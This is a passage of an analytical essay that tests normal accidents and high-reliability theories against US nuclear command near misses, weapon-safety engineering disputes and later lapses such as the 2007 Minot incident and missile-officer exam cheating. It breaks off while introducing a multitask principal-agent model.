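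The test was less tough on the technical side. Sagan describes large arsenals as complex by necessity and tightly coupled by design, because the forces had to be able to retaliate promptly while under attack. Perrow would therefore expect trouble even in an excellent organization. The cases are good evidence on whether such an organization can overcome a very dangerous technology, but weaker evidence on how it would do with a more forgiving one.

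Nearly all of the cases involve two commands, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, and the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watched for an attack. Philips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* retells many of the incidents step by step and follows Sagan where accounts differ. Philips was a physician who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, so he had a reason to pick alarming cases, but he also records several errors that someone caught quickly.

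### The test launch from Vandenberg

In October 1962, American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. They raised US forces to DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. The DEFCON scale runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 in war.

SAC wanted every missile it could get, so it secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas, kept its test nose cone because its crew was due to launch it that week. The crew launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on 26 October, without further orders from Washington. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a post by the analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, quotes Sagan's comment that senior leaders were carefully watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba while a US missile took off without their knowledge.

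Soviet intelligence might have found out that Vandenberg was arming its missiles. If it had then detected a launch, it could not have known that the launch was only a test. According to Sagan, nobody in the responsible organizations had thought this through.

Officials had planned and approved the test flight before the crisis. Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to connect the test with the crisis or wanted to send the Kremlin a message. If the commander missed the connection, the launch is an example of interactive complexity, because two routines that made sense separately became dangerous together. It is not an example of tight coupling, because the crew could have waited a week with almost no consequence. Krepon points out that Moscow had no early warning satellite in orbit in 1962, so American safeguards don't explain why the launch was harmless.

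That afternoon another crew launched a Titan II missile from Florida toward the South Pacific, also as a routine test. It worried radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they plotted its course. Philips reports that the radar sites were to receive advance notice of every test launch from then on, along with the countdown. The commands did learn something from that day's launches, but the new rule only kept American missiles from alarming American radar crews, not the Soviet Union.

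### The Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was preparing its first Minuteman missiles when the crisis began. In Philips's account, the Air Force sped up the work and did not wait for the usual handover procedures and safety checks. The first missile was ready on 26 October. The equipment and codes needed to launch it were normally stored separately, but no armed guards were free to escort them to and from the silo, so officers put everything in the silo. One person could then have launched a fully armed missile at a target in the US war plan, which the two-person rule was supposed to prevent.

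Sagan describes a more deliberate act, in which officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles so they could launch them immediately and independently, a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. The Independent reported these findings when Sagan presented them at a conference. The two accounts could describe different parts of the same hurried effort, but only Sagan's includes the altered evidence, and a shortage of guards is a much more innocent explanation than a wish to launch independently.

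Either way, the officers gained readiness by giving up protection against an unauthorized launch, leaving only their own discipline to prevent one. They also kept taking missiles off alert to correct defects, so it isn't clear how much usable force the shortcut added.

Malmstrom fits Perrow's theory poorly. Small failures did not combine to confuse the operators, and the people involved knew what they were doing. Hopkins raised this difficulty with adding interests and power to normal accidents theory. Complexity had little to do with the case, but it is strong evidence that readiness can override a safety rule in a disciplined organization.

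The altered evidence also kept senior commanders from finding out about the practice and correcting it. A crew in the next crisis would have had the same reasons to repeat it.

### A missile heading for Tampa

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at the Moorestown radar told NORAD by telephone that a missile was on its way from Cuba. They expected it to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9:02 passed with no explosion, Moorestown reported that someone had been running a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon. The operators had seen a real object where the tape had led them to expect a missile.

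Part of the effort to prepare for an attack had weakened two checks that should have caught the mistake. Other radars covered part of the same area and could have shown that Moorestown was wrong, but they were not working. The commands had been rushing unfinished radar stations into service, and Philips notes that the planned overlap between them was therefore not always available. Moorestown also normally received notice of passing satellites, but the facility that supplied it had been given other work for the duration of the crisis.

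This case fits Perrow's theory best. A tape, a satellite, a missing radar and a missing notice were each minor problems, but together they misled trained people, who had only minutes to work out what was happening.

At 5:26 p.m. on the same day, a newly operating radar at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the warning came from Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct it. By the time the report reached NORAD's commander, nothing had landed, and the warning was "given low credence". Doubting it may have been sensible after the morning's mistake, but a command that has just had a false alarm may also disbelieve a true one.

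According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after the events at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and Moorestown. Seventeen years later, on 9 November 1979, a tape caused another false alarm when an exercise running on NORAD's live computer system showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack on screens at four command centers. Several planes took off, including the president's airborne command post, though without the president. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no missiles, and ended the emergency after six minutes. After Congress's General Accounting Office investigated, the government built a separate site for running test tapes.

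The new site could not prevent other kinds of false alarm. In June 1980 a single faulty computer chip made the screens show varying numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The false alarm recurred three days later, while engineers were still looking for the cause. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. His first claim is close to normal accidents theory and his second to high-reliability theory.

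### The bomber over Thule

The United States built a large radar at Thule to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If SAC lost contact with it, officers would have to decide whether the communications had failed or a Soviet attack had destroyed the base.

On the night of 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters lost contact with NORAD and all three early warning radar sites. The links ran over several routes that were supposed to be independent, including commercial telephone lines, so it seemed very unlikely that all of them had failed by chance. SAC alerted its bases across the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines. SAC then reached a B-52 flying near Thule. Its crew radioed the radar station there and reported that there had been no attack. All the lines in fact ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

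The bomber was a truly independent backup, and it worked. High-reliability theorists could fairly cite the episode as support, since people used an extra channel to correct an error in minutes. The episode also gave SAC a good reason to want a plane near Thule at all times.

By the late 1960s there were three ways to learn whether the base still existed: direct radio, "bomb alarms" (sensors that would send a red signal on detecting a nuclear flash), and a B-52 that SAC kept circling overhead to relay messages and see whether an attack had begun. According to Sagan, SAC used the plane because it wanted to be absolutely sure of the warning and to control its source. The plane carried thermonuclear weapons because it belonged to a force of bombers kept in the air ready to attack, although an unarmed plane with a radio could have monitored the base.

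On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the B-52. The pilot tried to reach the base for an emergency landing, but the fire spread too quickly and the crew had to bail out. Nobody had time to contact SAC. The empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its weapons went off and, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, scattered radioactive material around the site, but there was no nuclear explosion.

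According to Philips, engineers could not then guarantee that an accidental explosion of this kind would stay non-nuclear. After a nuclear explosion near the base, the bomb alarm would have shown red and both the radio and the bomber would have gone silent, just as in a Soviet attack. SAC had added the bomber to resolve doubts about whether an attack had occurred, but the bomber itself could have caused a convincing false alarm. The other backup, the bomb alarm, malfunctioned during a power failure in November 1965, when circuit faults made the alarms for two cities show red and a federal emergency command center went on full alert.

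Sagan writes that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined the plane crashing this way. The White House had even less chance to consider it, because the map of bomber routes the president had approved showed no flights near Thule. SAC had apparently changed the route without telling him.

The crash led civilian leaders to end the airborne alert, a decision the Union of Concerned Scientists dates to the following day. But they were reacting to a series of crashes, not to the particular danger of a false warning. SAC still planned to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

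### Politics inside the commands

Sagan extended Perrow's theory to include what people inside an organization want. Some leaders may put safety first, but others care more about output, the size of their unit or their careers. He thinks this explains why organizations build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little from near misses.

Thule is the best example of goal conflict. SAC already had other means of learning about an attack, but it wanted its own, so it flew nuclear weapons over the radar it was monitoring. Commanders in Europe also raised readiness further than political leaders wanted. On 22 October 1962, the British prime minister and NATO's supreme commander agreed not to put NATO on alert, to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Several subordinate commanders raised their bases' readiness anyway. The head of Britain's bomber force later brought its nuclear forces to 15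 minutes' readiness without authorization from the prime minister or the defense minister.

However, a unit's interests could work against readiness as well as safety. In the mid-1950s SAC planned to move its bombers to overseas bases in a crisis, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them and weakened the force's ability to retaliate. When civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed this out, SAC officers resisted because they feared interference in their operations, embarrassment before Congress and damage to morale. The plan changed only after the analysts bypassed them and briefed senior air force leaders.

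The RAND dispute is also the clearest evidence for Sagan's claim about loyalty. Sagan argues that the shared culture high-reliability theorists value can also make people too concerned about their organization's reputation, dismissive of outsiders and dissenters, and willing to cover things up. The UNESP slides call this the dark side of discipline. The altered evidence at Malmstrom may be another example, though whoever altered it could have acted out of fear of punishment rather than loyalty.

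Sagan argues that leaders have a strong incentive to blame a low-ranking operator for an accident, because this clears them and is usually easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this and fear punishment, so they have good reason not to report incidents. The Malmstrom case supports the claim about concealment. But in none of the four main cases, as Sagan summarizes them, did a leader punish an operator to avoid fixing a procedure, so the claim about blame has less evidence.

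Concealment makes the historical record incomplete. Sagan says that higher authorities either never heard of the problems he found in the 1962 cases or did not recognize how serious they were. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, writes that even presidents and defense secretaries were often unaware of the number and seriousness of the dangers. For years the military put the number of serious nuclear weapons accidents at no more than 32. Schlosser disputes this figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), saying that the official list contains errors and omits important events. The archives therefore give only a minimum number of near misses. They are also a poor guide to how often the same operations went well, because uneventful operations leave few records.

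According to Sagan, the commands repeated many of their earlier accident-prone operations during the alert of October 1973, which took place during the Arab-Israeli war. Philips describes an incident at a Michigan base where mechanics repairing a klaxon accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their planes and started the engines, but the duty officer realized that the alarm was false and recalled them before any plane left the ground. In a similar incident in 1962, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring mistake at a Wisconsin airfield turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone drove onto the runway to stop them. The people on duty reacted well both times, but in 1973 the commands still had alarms that a wiring or repair error could set off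 during a crisis.

### The exchange of 1994

Researchers from both camps responded to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* in 1994. Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote, in a passage its publisher quotes, that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Unlike Hopkins, he treated the material on interests and power as an improvement to his own theory.

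In his response, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had not proposed the optimistic theory that Sagan was testing. He said the group had described how a few organizations ran hazardous operations with very few failures, and had not promised that good organization could prevent accidents. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, reports La Porte's view that the group had chosen organizations in which a "normal accident" was always latent. On this view the two approaches do not really compete, because Perrow explains where the danger comes from and the Berkeley studies describe how people keep it in check.

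If so, the studies are less useful to anyone deciding whether a hazardous system is acceptable. But later writers such as Dietterich do recommend copying these organizations, and Sagan's test applies to that recommendation even if La Porte never made it.

The title of Sagan's own paper, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", suggests a change of emphasis from choosing between two existing theories to explaining how interests inside an organization make it more or less reliable.

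The two camps also disagreed about particular practices. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, identifies two main disputes: whether an organization can combine central and local control, and whether redundancy makes it safer. On redundancy, Haavik cites the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second O-ring to back up the one that failed, but cold weather made both fail. The telephone lines of 1961 also shared a hidden dependency. The bomber that reported on the radar that night did not share it, but could have destroyed the other channels by crashing. Engineers who check only whether backups share a part or a cable would have missed this danger.

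Leveson and colleagues' criticism that both camps confuse reliability with safety also applies here. The bomber over Thule made SAC's warning more reliable, but it also carried weapons that could have caused a false warning. The two sides could have agreed on both facts and still argued about whether redundancy "works". Haavik finds that their debate has hardly changed over the years. Part of the reason may be that they were answering different questions.

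### Danger or working safeguards?

No US nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. A near miss can mean that the system caught an error as designed, or that everyone was lucky and the luck will run out. Sagan called this problem "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase Ford (2010) takes up in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*. Ford observes that defenders of current nuclear postures are more comfortable with the risks, while critics, especially disarmament advocates, tend to credit luck. People's conclusions about past incidents may therefore depend on the policy they already prefer.

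There is a good case for the safeguards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which is worried about these weapons, explains that designers build them so that several things must go wrong before one can explode or launch by mistake. In most past incidents only one or two did, so many posed no serious risk in themselves. SAC's bombers flew about 20 million miles around the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. Waltz argues more generally that countries with nuclear weapons will take good care of them because "They have every incentive to do so", and all of them have managed it so far.

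The same organization also warns that failures were routine and that each one left fewer working safeguards against the next. Several failures are more likely to coincide in a crisis, when people are hurried and confused. At Moorestown, for example, the crisis had helped to remove the checks that would have exposed the error.

The number of incidents alone doesn't show how great the risk of nuclear war was, because nobody has measured how likely each incident was to cause one. Suppose that each of Philips's 20 mishaps had an independent chance *p* of leading to nuclear war. The chance that at least one of them would have done so is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 18 percent if *p* was 1 in 100 and about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, if *p* was 1 in 10,000. Readers who agree on every incident can therefore find the list terrifying or reassuring, depending on the value of *p* they assume.

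Hellman suggests looking at how each danger passed. He imagines a weighted coin that has landed on tails 66 times in a row. If it fell flat at once every time, it is probably weighted heavily toward tails, but the run is less reassuring if it sometimes teetered on its edge. He counts 1962 as a year when it teetered, and notes that President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Those odds mostly concerned decisions by the two governments rather than accidents inside the commands.

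This approach gives mixed results for Sagan's cases. At Vandenberg nothing stopped the launch, and the outcome depended on what the Soviet Union could detect and how it would react. At Malmstrom officers had removed the physical barriers, so safety depended on nobody wanting to misuse the missiles. At Moorestown the planned cross-check was missing. The alarm ended when the predicted time passed without an explosion, and NORAD had avoided any irreversible step in the meantime. At Thule the weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion, perhaps because of good design, luck or both. In all four cases, either at least one intended safeguard was missing or nobody had foreseen the problem.

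In other incidents, people made up for a missing safeguard. A driver stopped the fighters in Wisconsin, and officers in 1979 checked the radars before believing their screens. Sagan tends to credit individual common sense and luck. A high-reliability theorist would answer that training and good selection are meant to put sensible people on duty. Both explanations could be true of the same officer. Separating them would require a comparison with less well-trained crews facing similar alarms, and the archives do not contain one.

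Sagan searched a large organization's files for trouble, so his choice of cases has the opposite weakness to the Berkeley group's. Any organization with thousands of weapons and decades of alerts would have some alarming files. His strongest evidence is therefore what happened after the near misses, rather than how many there were. High-reliability theory predicts learning, but the commands often failed to learn or did so only after outsiders stepped in. The rule on notifying radar sites is a minor exception.

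The always/never dilemma forced some risk on the commands, so not every risk they accepted was a failure of judgment. Ford cites an estimate that in the late Cold War about 90 percent of the Minuteman missiles could launch within three minutes of an order. This left little time to discover a mistake, but it also made a surprise attack less attractive to the Soviet Union. Deterring such an attack can justify a fast-launching missile, but it does not justify putting bombs on the plane over Thule or hiding what happened at Malmstrom.

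In the passage that Milan quotes, Sagan concedes that the commands did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. If that is true, something his theory leaves out was helping them, which is awkward for the theory. Alert records cannot show how much of that help came from the crews' skill, luck, or the design of the weapons.

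## What nuclear weapons engineering records show

Alert records can't be used to tell good design from good luck. Engineering records are more useful for this because they usually concern a single part, including what it would do, how much money it would cost, how many minutes or miles of range would be lost, and when it was installed. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) gives the fullest account of the American disputes. Stevens worked on weapon safety at Sandia for about three decades and took part in many of the arguments, so he is not a neutral source. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) later brought many of the same episodes to a wide audience.

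### Coded locks

Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only when it received a specific series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had been briefed on the switch, toured NATO bases with members of Congress who were worried about who really controlled the American weapons there. After he returned, he realized that the switch could keep a weapon inert until someone sent a code.

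Three high-level committees studied the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons in 1961, and some of their studies concluded that ordinary security measures were enough. Schlosser writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders of SAC and NATO's forces all opposed locks. The services also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. An early version of the lock took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open, after two people had each entered half of a four-digit code.

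In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all US nuclear weapons deployed to support NATO. Civilian pressure had led to this order in about eighteen months, without an accident to prompt it. The batteries that powered the locks caused problems at first, and Sandia sent two engineers to help the troops. Stevens recalls that some soldiers thought civilians had forced the locks on them and put their missions at risk, and that the resentment lasted for decades.

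Their worry had some basis. According to The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, designers gave the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile a safety device that later turned out to leave the warhead unable to fire. SAC had a further reason to fear delay. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that planners had built a system to drive the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". In such a system, a code that arrived a few minutes late would be useless.

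Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman, the Air Force's main land-based missile, maintains that until 1977 the code that unlocked these missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), it added that a crew must first enable, or unlock, the missile, and that two launch control centers must then command it to launch, using codes that the centers do not store.

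Blair responds by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the June 1973 version, the eight code switches are set to zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has the crew turn the enable switch without first dialing in anything. A step for inserting an unlock code first appears in the March 1978 version. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, according to which SAC had to end each launch center's independent ability to launch "by removing the launch enable code" from it. This is the best evidence in the dispute because it does not depend on anyone's memory, and SAC could not have removed a code that the centers did not have. The crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, even if the Air Force has some technical reason for not calling the zeros a code. The Air Force's denial also omits the 1977 change.

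Even with the zeros, a launch still required two officers. But Blair says that crew members often slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that their superiors ignored it. SAC then wanted to save money by cutting the number of crews, which meant the remaining crews would have to serve more often. SAC therefore decided to let one officer nap during a shift and, to compensate, installed panels that required a code from higher authority.

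The new panels reduced readiness, because a crew could no longer fire unless the code got through. SAC accepted this to save on staff. The idea of such a lock was by then at least 14 years old. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a memo called "Permissive Link for Minuteman" from August 1963. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in 1963, had won the argument over the locks and believed that he had seen to them himself. He was outraged when Blair told him many years later about the zeros, which people below him had used to make the locks useless.

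### Goldsboro and the first refits

In January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell as the plane broke up. Three of the eight crew members died. One bomb parachuted down with little damage, while the other fell free and broke apart. Neither exploded, and a piece containing uranium is still under the waterlogged farmland. Classification rules kept Stevens from describing what examiners found inside the bombs. Schlosser argues that in several accidents of this kind, crossed wires or a decayed safety switch could have caused a nuclear explosion.

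Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made these bombs respond better to such a crash, but the kits were still in the supply pipeline and the Air Force had not yet installed them. The military then took every bomb of this type off deployment until the work was done. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that units fitted safety parts on time.

The following year, crews unloading four bombs from an alert plane overseas found the bombs' safety switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months looking for the cause. A loose nut in the aircraft had connected an unused radar-heating circuit to a line that armed the bombs. The Pentagon did not classify the event as an accident. The fault is a very good example of Perrow's interactive complexity, but Souder's persistence is also what high-reliability theorists would hope for.

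Also in 1962, engineers found that emissions from friendly radios and radars might trigger a component in another type of bomb, the B27. This time the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, acted before a crash occurred. It had the bombs made inert at once, which left the military unable to use them until the part was replaced.

### Peurifoy's campaign

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on nuclear weapons, set numerical standards for safety. They are reprinted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by three physicists under Sidney Drell. The standards limited the chance that faulty components would cause a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any accident. They also limited the chance of a nuclear yield above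 four pounds of TNT to one in a million if the conventional explosive went off at a single point.

Sandia's solution, ready in 1972, sealed the critical electrical parts inside a barrier with two "strong links" as the only way in. One link closes when it receives a coded signal from the crew, and the other closes when the weapon moves as it would in a real delivery. Tests suggested that an accident would defeat a single link in fewer than one in a thousand cases. If the links fail independently, the chance of an accident defeating both is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

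The low risk depends on the two strong links failing independently. If a fire that destroyed one always destroyed the other, the risk would return to one in a thousand. Designers therefore added a "weak link", a part that the bomb needs in order to fire and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links, so a fire should disable the bomb before it opens a path to the detonators. The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive, but warned that nobody can confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

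Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. By the end of that year he had concluded that the older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk in a fire or crash, and he proposed refitting them. His first opponents were two Sandia vice presidents, who objected when the laboratory's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974. They argued that a refit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

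Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, decided to put the warning in writing. In November 1974 Fowler sent a letter to General Ernest Graves, who ran the civilian side of the government's weapons program. Fowler recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four others. In the meantime, he wrote, it should tell the defense secretary about the danger and keep the weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

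According to Stevens, most of the response was to delay by requesting further study. Sandia showed visitors a display of weapon parts damaged by fires and impacts, and by 1990 its staff had briefed about 5,000 people. The display angered Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons. Cotter had promoted the coded lock as an engineer at Sandia.

In March 1979 the Pentagon accepted in principle the goal of a safer stockpile. It approved only two of the proposed refits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. Refits could go ahead only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. A presidential task group found it "distressing" that the government knew of technical remedies in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

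The military sometimes objected to safety measures for reasons other than readiness. The first bomb with the new strong links, the B61-5, entered production in 1977. The aging F-4 fighter could not send the bomb the necessary signal in flight, so designers put a bypass switch on the bomb's case. The Air Force chose to bypass one of the two strong links as soon as a crew loaded the bomb, and to leave it bypassed throughout the alert. Stray voltages had occurred in F-4s before, and one had operated a bomb's safety component. Leon Smith of Sandia inspected the arrangement at a base in West Germany and concluded that crews could follow a safer procedure, using the bypass just before takeoff, and still meet their deadline. The reviewers recommended approving the Air Force's rules anyway. Sandia did not take the matter higher, partly because the F-4 would soon stop carrying nuclear weapons.

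Two accidents in September 1980 should have strengthened Peurifoy's case. At Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, an engine caught fire on a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. A few days later, near Damascus, Arkansas, a repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet down the silo of a Titan II missile and pierced the missile's fuel tank. According to The Nation, he was using the wrong kind of wrench because the right one was not at hand and the team was behind schedule.

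Scott Sagan's *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, reviews Schlosser's account of the Damascus accident. The local commander wanted to open the silo and let the fuel vapor escape, but SAC headquarters overruled him. Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went in to try to stop the leak. Livingston switched on a fan, a spark set off the vapor, and the explosion threw the warhead about 200 yards from the silo. The warhead did not detonate, but Livingston died. The Air Force then said that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, which Kennedy strongly disputed. Sagan's claim that leaders blame operators has better support here than in the 1962 alert records.

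Peurifoy briefed the Air Force's inspector general, Howard Leaf, in January 1981. Leaf took an interest, which led SAC to improve firefighting at its bases and change how B-52 crews started their engines on alert. These changes were useful and much quicker than refitting a warhead. But the SRAM-A, a short-range missile without strong links, stayed on alert bombers for almost another decade.

In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to the Energy Department about the older weapons and got no reply. The following year Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed another warning, which also got no reply. His staff had addressed it to the department's undersecretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to a lower official to maintain good relations.

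Peurifoy got around these officials by chance. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in April 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the subject with the new energy secretary, James Watkins, whom he was about to meet. Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, both received briefings. But the missile was still on alert in May 1990, when the *Washington Post* revealed the dispute. Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert bombers in June and made the ban permanent in December.

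A Pentagon official had meanwhile insisted on a study to quantify the risk, although Sandia's engineers thought burning weapons behaved too unpredictably for that. The study still found the missile's safety inadequate. The House Armed Services Committee's panel sensibly concluded that those who say a weapon is safe should have to prove it.

Stevens credits persistence, luck and the leak, and dismisses the idea that the laboratories' directors caused the change. The leak does explain the timing. But the Cold War was also ending, so giving up an alert missile was a much smaller loss than it would have been in 1974. Fowler's letter gave later reviewers a dated record of the warning to cite, but it took almost sixteen years and newspaper coverage for its main recommendation to be carried out for this missile.

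Some repairs were faster. Once engineers recognized a serious fault in some nuclear artillery shells, the government modified them quickly, and the Drell panel called the response exemplary. By the start of 1990, about 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the strong-link system.

### Explosive and propellant on Trident

The panel found a harder trade-off aboard the Navy's submarines. To fit three rocket stages into the Trident II missile, designers had arranged its warheads around the third-stage motor instead of on top of it. The motor burned a high-energy propellant that can detonate, and the W88 warheads contained a conventional high explosive that can also detonate in an accident. If someone dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads, which could release a cloud of plutonium or possibly even cause a nuclear explosion.

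Safer materials existed for both parts. An impact at about 100 miles per hour can set off the conventional explosive, while the "insensitive" kind withstands impacts up to roughly 1,200. A charge of about a thousandth of an ounce can detonate the high-energy propellant, but it takes more than 350 ounces to detonate the alternative. The House Armed Services Committee's panel set out what each change would cost:

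| Change | Cost in military performance |
|---|---|
| Safer propellant in the third stage | Less than 4 percent of maximum range |
| Insensitive explosive in the warheads | A modestly lower yield, or about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight |

In 1983 officials rejected the insensitive explosive because the Navy required maximum range with a full load of eight warheads. They also judged that it would add little safety, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the choice of propellant had also weakened the case for a safer warhead, since a fire-resistant design seemed pointless so close to a motor that could explode. Each dangerous material made replacing the other seem less worthwhile, so only someone who considered the two together would see the potential benefit of a safer missile.

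Losing a tenth of the missile's range would make a submarine less safe, because it would have a smaller area of ocean to hide in. The panel took this seriously and asked for an immediate policy review rather than an automatic redesign. It also noted that the Navy could avoid this particular loading accident by putting the missile into its tube before attaching the warheads. If arms control reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a version with all the safer materials might fly farther than the existing one.

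A later journal article, *Nuclear weapons safety*, reached a similar conclusion about Trident. It found that the changes would have only a minor effect on operations, especially with fewer warheads per missile, but would cost several billion dollars and require a small number of nuclear tests. The Navy kept the W88's conventional explosive. Readiness had been a good reason for the design in 1983, but by the 1990s the main obstacle to changing it was the expense of modifying a missile already in service.

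The panel was also concerned that submarine crews could physically launch without a code from outside, even though they were required to have an outside order. It praised the Navy's tight procedures but asked whether this arrangement should continue.

Elsewhere in the arsenal, much of the safety improvement came from retiring old weapons rather than refitting them. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the mid-1990s, judged that the weapons the United States planned to keep were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, though fire could still scatter plutonium. The vice presidents who opposed Peurifoy in 1974 were partly right that old weapons would eventually be retired, but crews kept some of them on alert for many more years.

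### What inspections missed

Strong links cannot help a crew that does not know it is carrying nuclear weapons. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly mounted six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52. The pilots flew them to Louisiana thinking that the missiles had no nuclear warheads. The plane sat on the ground at the two bases for a total of more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. In The American Scholar, Sagan explains that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed that someone else would. In an emergency, the pilots would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons because they did not know that any were on board.

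A unit can pass its inspections and still have habits like these. In 2014, Air Force investigators looking into drug use by missile officers found cheating on the officers' mandatory monthly tests. They first identified 34 cheats, and 92 officers eventually lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Few of them were probably in danger of failing, since the average score was 95.5 percent when officers retook the exams under close supervision. As a former officer told the Council for a Livable World, they cheated "to get 100s" because promotion had come to depend on perfect marks.

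Honest exam results, averaging about 95, would have shown Air Force instructors which procedures confused people and commanders which crews needed more training. When everyone scores 100, they lose that information, and the unit looks excellent to an inspector. Cheating also increases the pressure to cheat, because once most officers have perfect scores, one who works alone and gets 95 looks like the weakest in the squadron. Making the exam harder would only increase the temptation, as long as anything below 100 counted against an officer's career.

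The retest also suggests that these officers knew their jobs well. The cheating limited what their superiors could learn more than it reduced the crews' ability to launch or guard a missile. For the same reason, a long list of reported faults can be a better sign than a spotless record. Blair cites nearly 1,500 minor nuclear weapons incidents that the Air Force recorded between 2009 and 2013, some of them deliberate violations of safety rules. He treats the number as evidence of poor safety, but it also shows that people were still filing reports.

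Those reports help only if they reach someone who can act on them. CBS News' *Air Force withheld nuclear mishap from Pentagon review team* (2016) describes an accident in which airmen's errors caused $1.8 million in damage to a missile. The Air Force did not tell the reviewers sent by the Pentagon to examine its nuclear forces about the accident. It later kept the investigation report secret, although its own policy called for publishing such reports.

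## What formal models and experiments show

In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating, much as the missile officers cheated to get perfect scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) cite her case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and explain when strong rewards do this kind of damage. Models like theirs can isolate a single cause, which archives rarely allow, but they only show what follows from their assumptions. Experiments test some of those assumptions on people, usually in a setting much simpler than a company.

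### Rewards for the task that managers can measure

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer measures some of them imperfectly and pays a salary plus a bonus that rises with measured performance. The burden of working depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome. The employee will therefore work on two tasks only if the last hour on each earns the same. If the employer cannot measure one task, that task earns no bonus, so the employee will work on both only if the other earns no bonus either.

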